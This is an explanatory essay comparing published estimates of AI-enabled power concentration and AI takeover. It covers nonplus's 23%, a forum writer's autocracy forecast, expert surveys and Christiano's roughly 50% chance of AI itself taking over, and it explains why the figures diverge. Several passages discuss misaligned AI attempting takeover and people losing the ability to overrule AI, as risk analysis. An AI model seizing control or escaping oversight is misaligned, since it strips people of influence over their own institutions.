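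Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. According to nonplus, the figure is this low mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in. Governments have ways to restrain a company. In 2026, the US government delayed one of Anthropic's models with export controls and moved most of its classified work to other suppliers within months. But a government might not see the danger in time, because developers have to report very little about how they use their models internally. A head of government who was working with the company might not want to stop it, which helps explain why that partnership is one of the largest routes.

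The 23% assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century. It also assumes that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If $C$ means that both conditions hold, and $q$ is the chance that fewer than 25 people take control when they don't both hold, the overall probability is:

$$P(C) \times 0.23 + (1 - P(C)) \times q$$

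Suppose, for illustration, that $P(C)$ is 40%. The worlds that meet both conditions then contribute about 9 percentage points to the overall probability, and company leaders acting alone account for about 3 of those points. The overall probability is higher than 9% if $q$ is above zero, which is possible because a small group might take control with AI that was less than superintelligent, or that obeyed it imperfectly but well enough. If $q$ were 5%, the overall probability would be about 12%.

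Multiplying an 80% chance of superintelligence this century by a 50% chance of solving alignment if it arrives gives 40%. Both inputs are open to dispute. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives AI itself about a 50% chance of taking over if people build it as fast and as easily as they can. This differs from the chance that alignment fails, because a misaligned AI could try to take over and lose, and people may choose to go more slowly. On the chance of superintelligence, Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

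On this calculation, progress on alignment would make power concentration more likely. If the chance of solving alignment rose from 50% to 75%, $P(C)$ would rise to 60% and the contribution from those worlds to about 14 points. AI would be less likely to take over by itself, but a small group of people would be more likely to have AI that served them reliably. The overall danger could rise or fall, depending on how much the risk of AI takeover had dropped.

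All these calculations start from a very uncertain figure. nonplus gives wide ranges and describes the method as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a guess into parts can expose inconsistencies and lets readers replace a number they disagree with. But it doesn't make the inputs more accurate, and if the same optimism or pessimism affects all of them, the errors won't cancel out.

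### Why the estimates are so far apart

One forum writer estimates a 55–65% chance that the world will become a "stable autocracy" within 20 years. The writer's simulation assumes that people are slow to recognise mass job losses as a crisis, that laws take years more, and that AI companies then weaken those laws through lobbying. The writer also treats the leading companies as a fairly unified group and admits probably giving too little weight to the rivalry between the US and China.

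| Estimate by | Outcome | Time span | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Catastrophic harm from power centralization | By September 2030 | No new measures against AI risks | 18% |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | No end date | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment | 23% |
| Forum writer | At most ten entities control over 60% of economic power, and democratic means can't reverse it | 20 years | None | 55–65% |
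| Christiano | AI itself takes over | No end date | People build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |

The forum writer's outcome depends heavily on what counts as an entity. The ten largest national economies already produce about two-thirds of world output, so if countries count, the world has arguably passed the 60% threshold and only irreversibility is missing. If only companies count, the world is very far from the threshold. No company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours, so the ten largest together earn less than 10%. Millions of citizens or shareholders could also have some say in what the ten entities do, whereas nonplus counts individual people.

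Some outcomes that leave most people powerless would not count as fewer than 25 people taking control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of influence in which institutions could stop serving people without anyone ending up in charge. This outcome would not be included in the 23%, but an expert in the survey could have called it catastrophic.

People may also accept the same argument up to different steps. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate three steps towards permanent disempowerment: AI takes over important decisions, people lose meaningful influence, and they lose any realistic way to regain it. They point out that handing over decisions does not establish the last step, because people may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or reform the institutions that use it. Concentrated power is not always permanent either. The Supreme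 Court, for example, broke up Standard Oil. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability, and they say that each step needs its own evidence.

Suppose the first step has an 80% chance, the second has a 50% chance if the first happens, and the third has a 30% chance if the second happens. Three people who agreed on all of this could announce very different risks:

| What the person counts as the danger | Calculation | Probability |
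|---|---|---|
| AI takes over important decisions | 0.8 | 80% |
| People also lose meaningful influence | 0.8 × 0.5 | 40% |
| They also can't get it back | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 12% |

Time spans can hide a disagreement as well as create one. If the risk were the same every year, the forum writer's 60% over 20 years would be equivalent to this much over five:

$$1 - (1 - 0.6)^{5/20} \approx 20\%$$

This is close to the experts' 18%, but the forum writer is still much more pessimistic, because an irreversible autocracy is a far more extreme outcome than a $100 billion loss. A constant yearly risk is also unrealistic. If a takeover requires superintelligence, nearly all the risk would fall in the years around its arrival.

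Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition, condition and deadline. The forum writer expects AI companies to gain so much influence over governments that new laws hardly restrain them, while nonplus expects governments to be the main obstacle to a company leader. The record so far is mixed. AI companies have failed to persuade Congress to ban state regulation, and Anthropic lost its dispute with the Pentagon, but these companies have rivals a few months behind them, and a company with a long lead would be stronger.

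### How much weight the numbers can bear

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to catastrophe estimates that only seem precise. Its two writers, who have long criticised what they see as environmental alarmism, say they have no special expertise in AI. They want people to examine the path to each catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind the numbers. They expect most new risks to resemble old ones much more than either alarmed people or their critics admit. Their objection is a good reason to distrust a figure given without its reasoning, but the estimate by nonplus partly meets it by listing the routes and the obstacles that matter. A reader who thinks a government would fail to notice a company's rise can see which part of the 23% to raise.

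The next few years will provide little evidence about who is right. On average, the experts gave an 82% chance that power centralization would cause no catastrophe by September 2030, and a sceptic who put the risk at 1% would have given 99%. If none occurs, the result would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 99/82, or about 1.2. Estimates that cover a century will take even longer to test.

Surveys are more informative about priorities, because a panel that exaggerates every risk may still rank the risks sensibly. But the ranking could depend on the time span. Ball writes that his team at OpenAI was founded on the idea that concentration of power is the largest risk in the long run. The experts ranked it level with several other risks, but they were considering only the next five years.

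A rough number can be enough for some decisions. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Even if the experts' 18% were ten times too high, a chance of about 2% would probably justify spending a good deal on prevention. But a government couldn't use the estimate to decide whether to spend the money on preventing coups or on breaking up monopolies, because the experts gave one figure for both.
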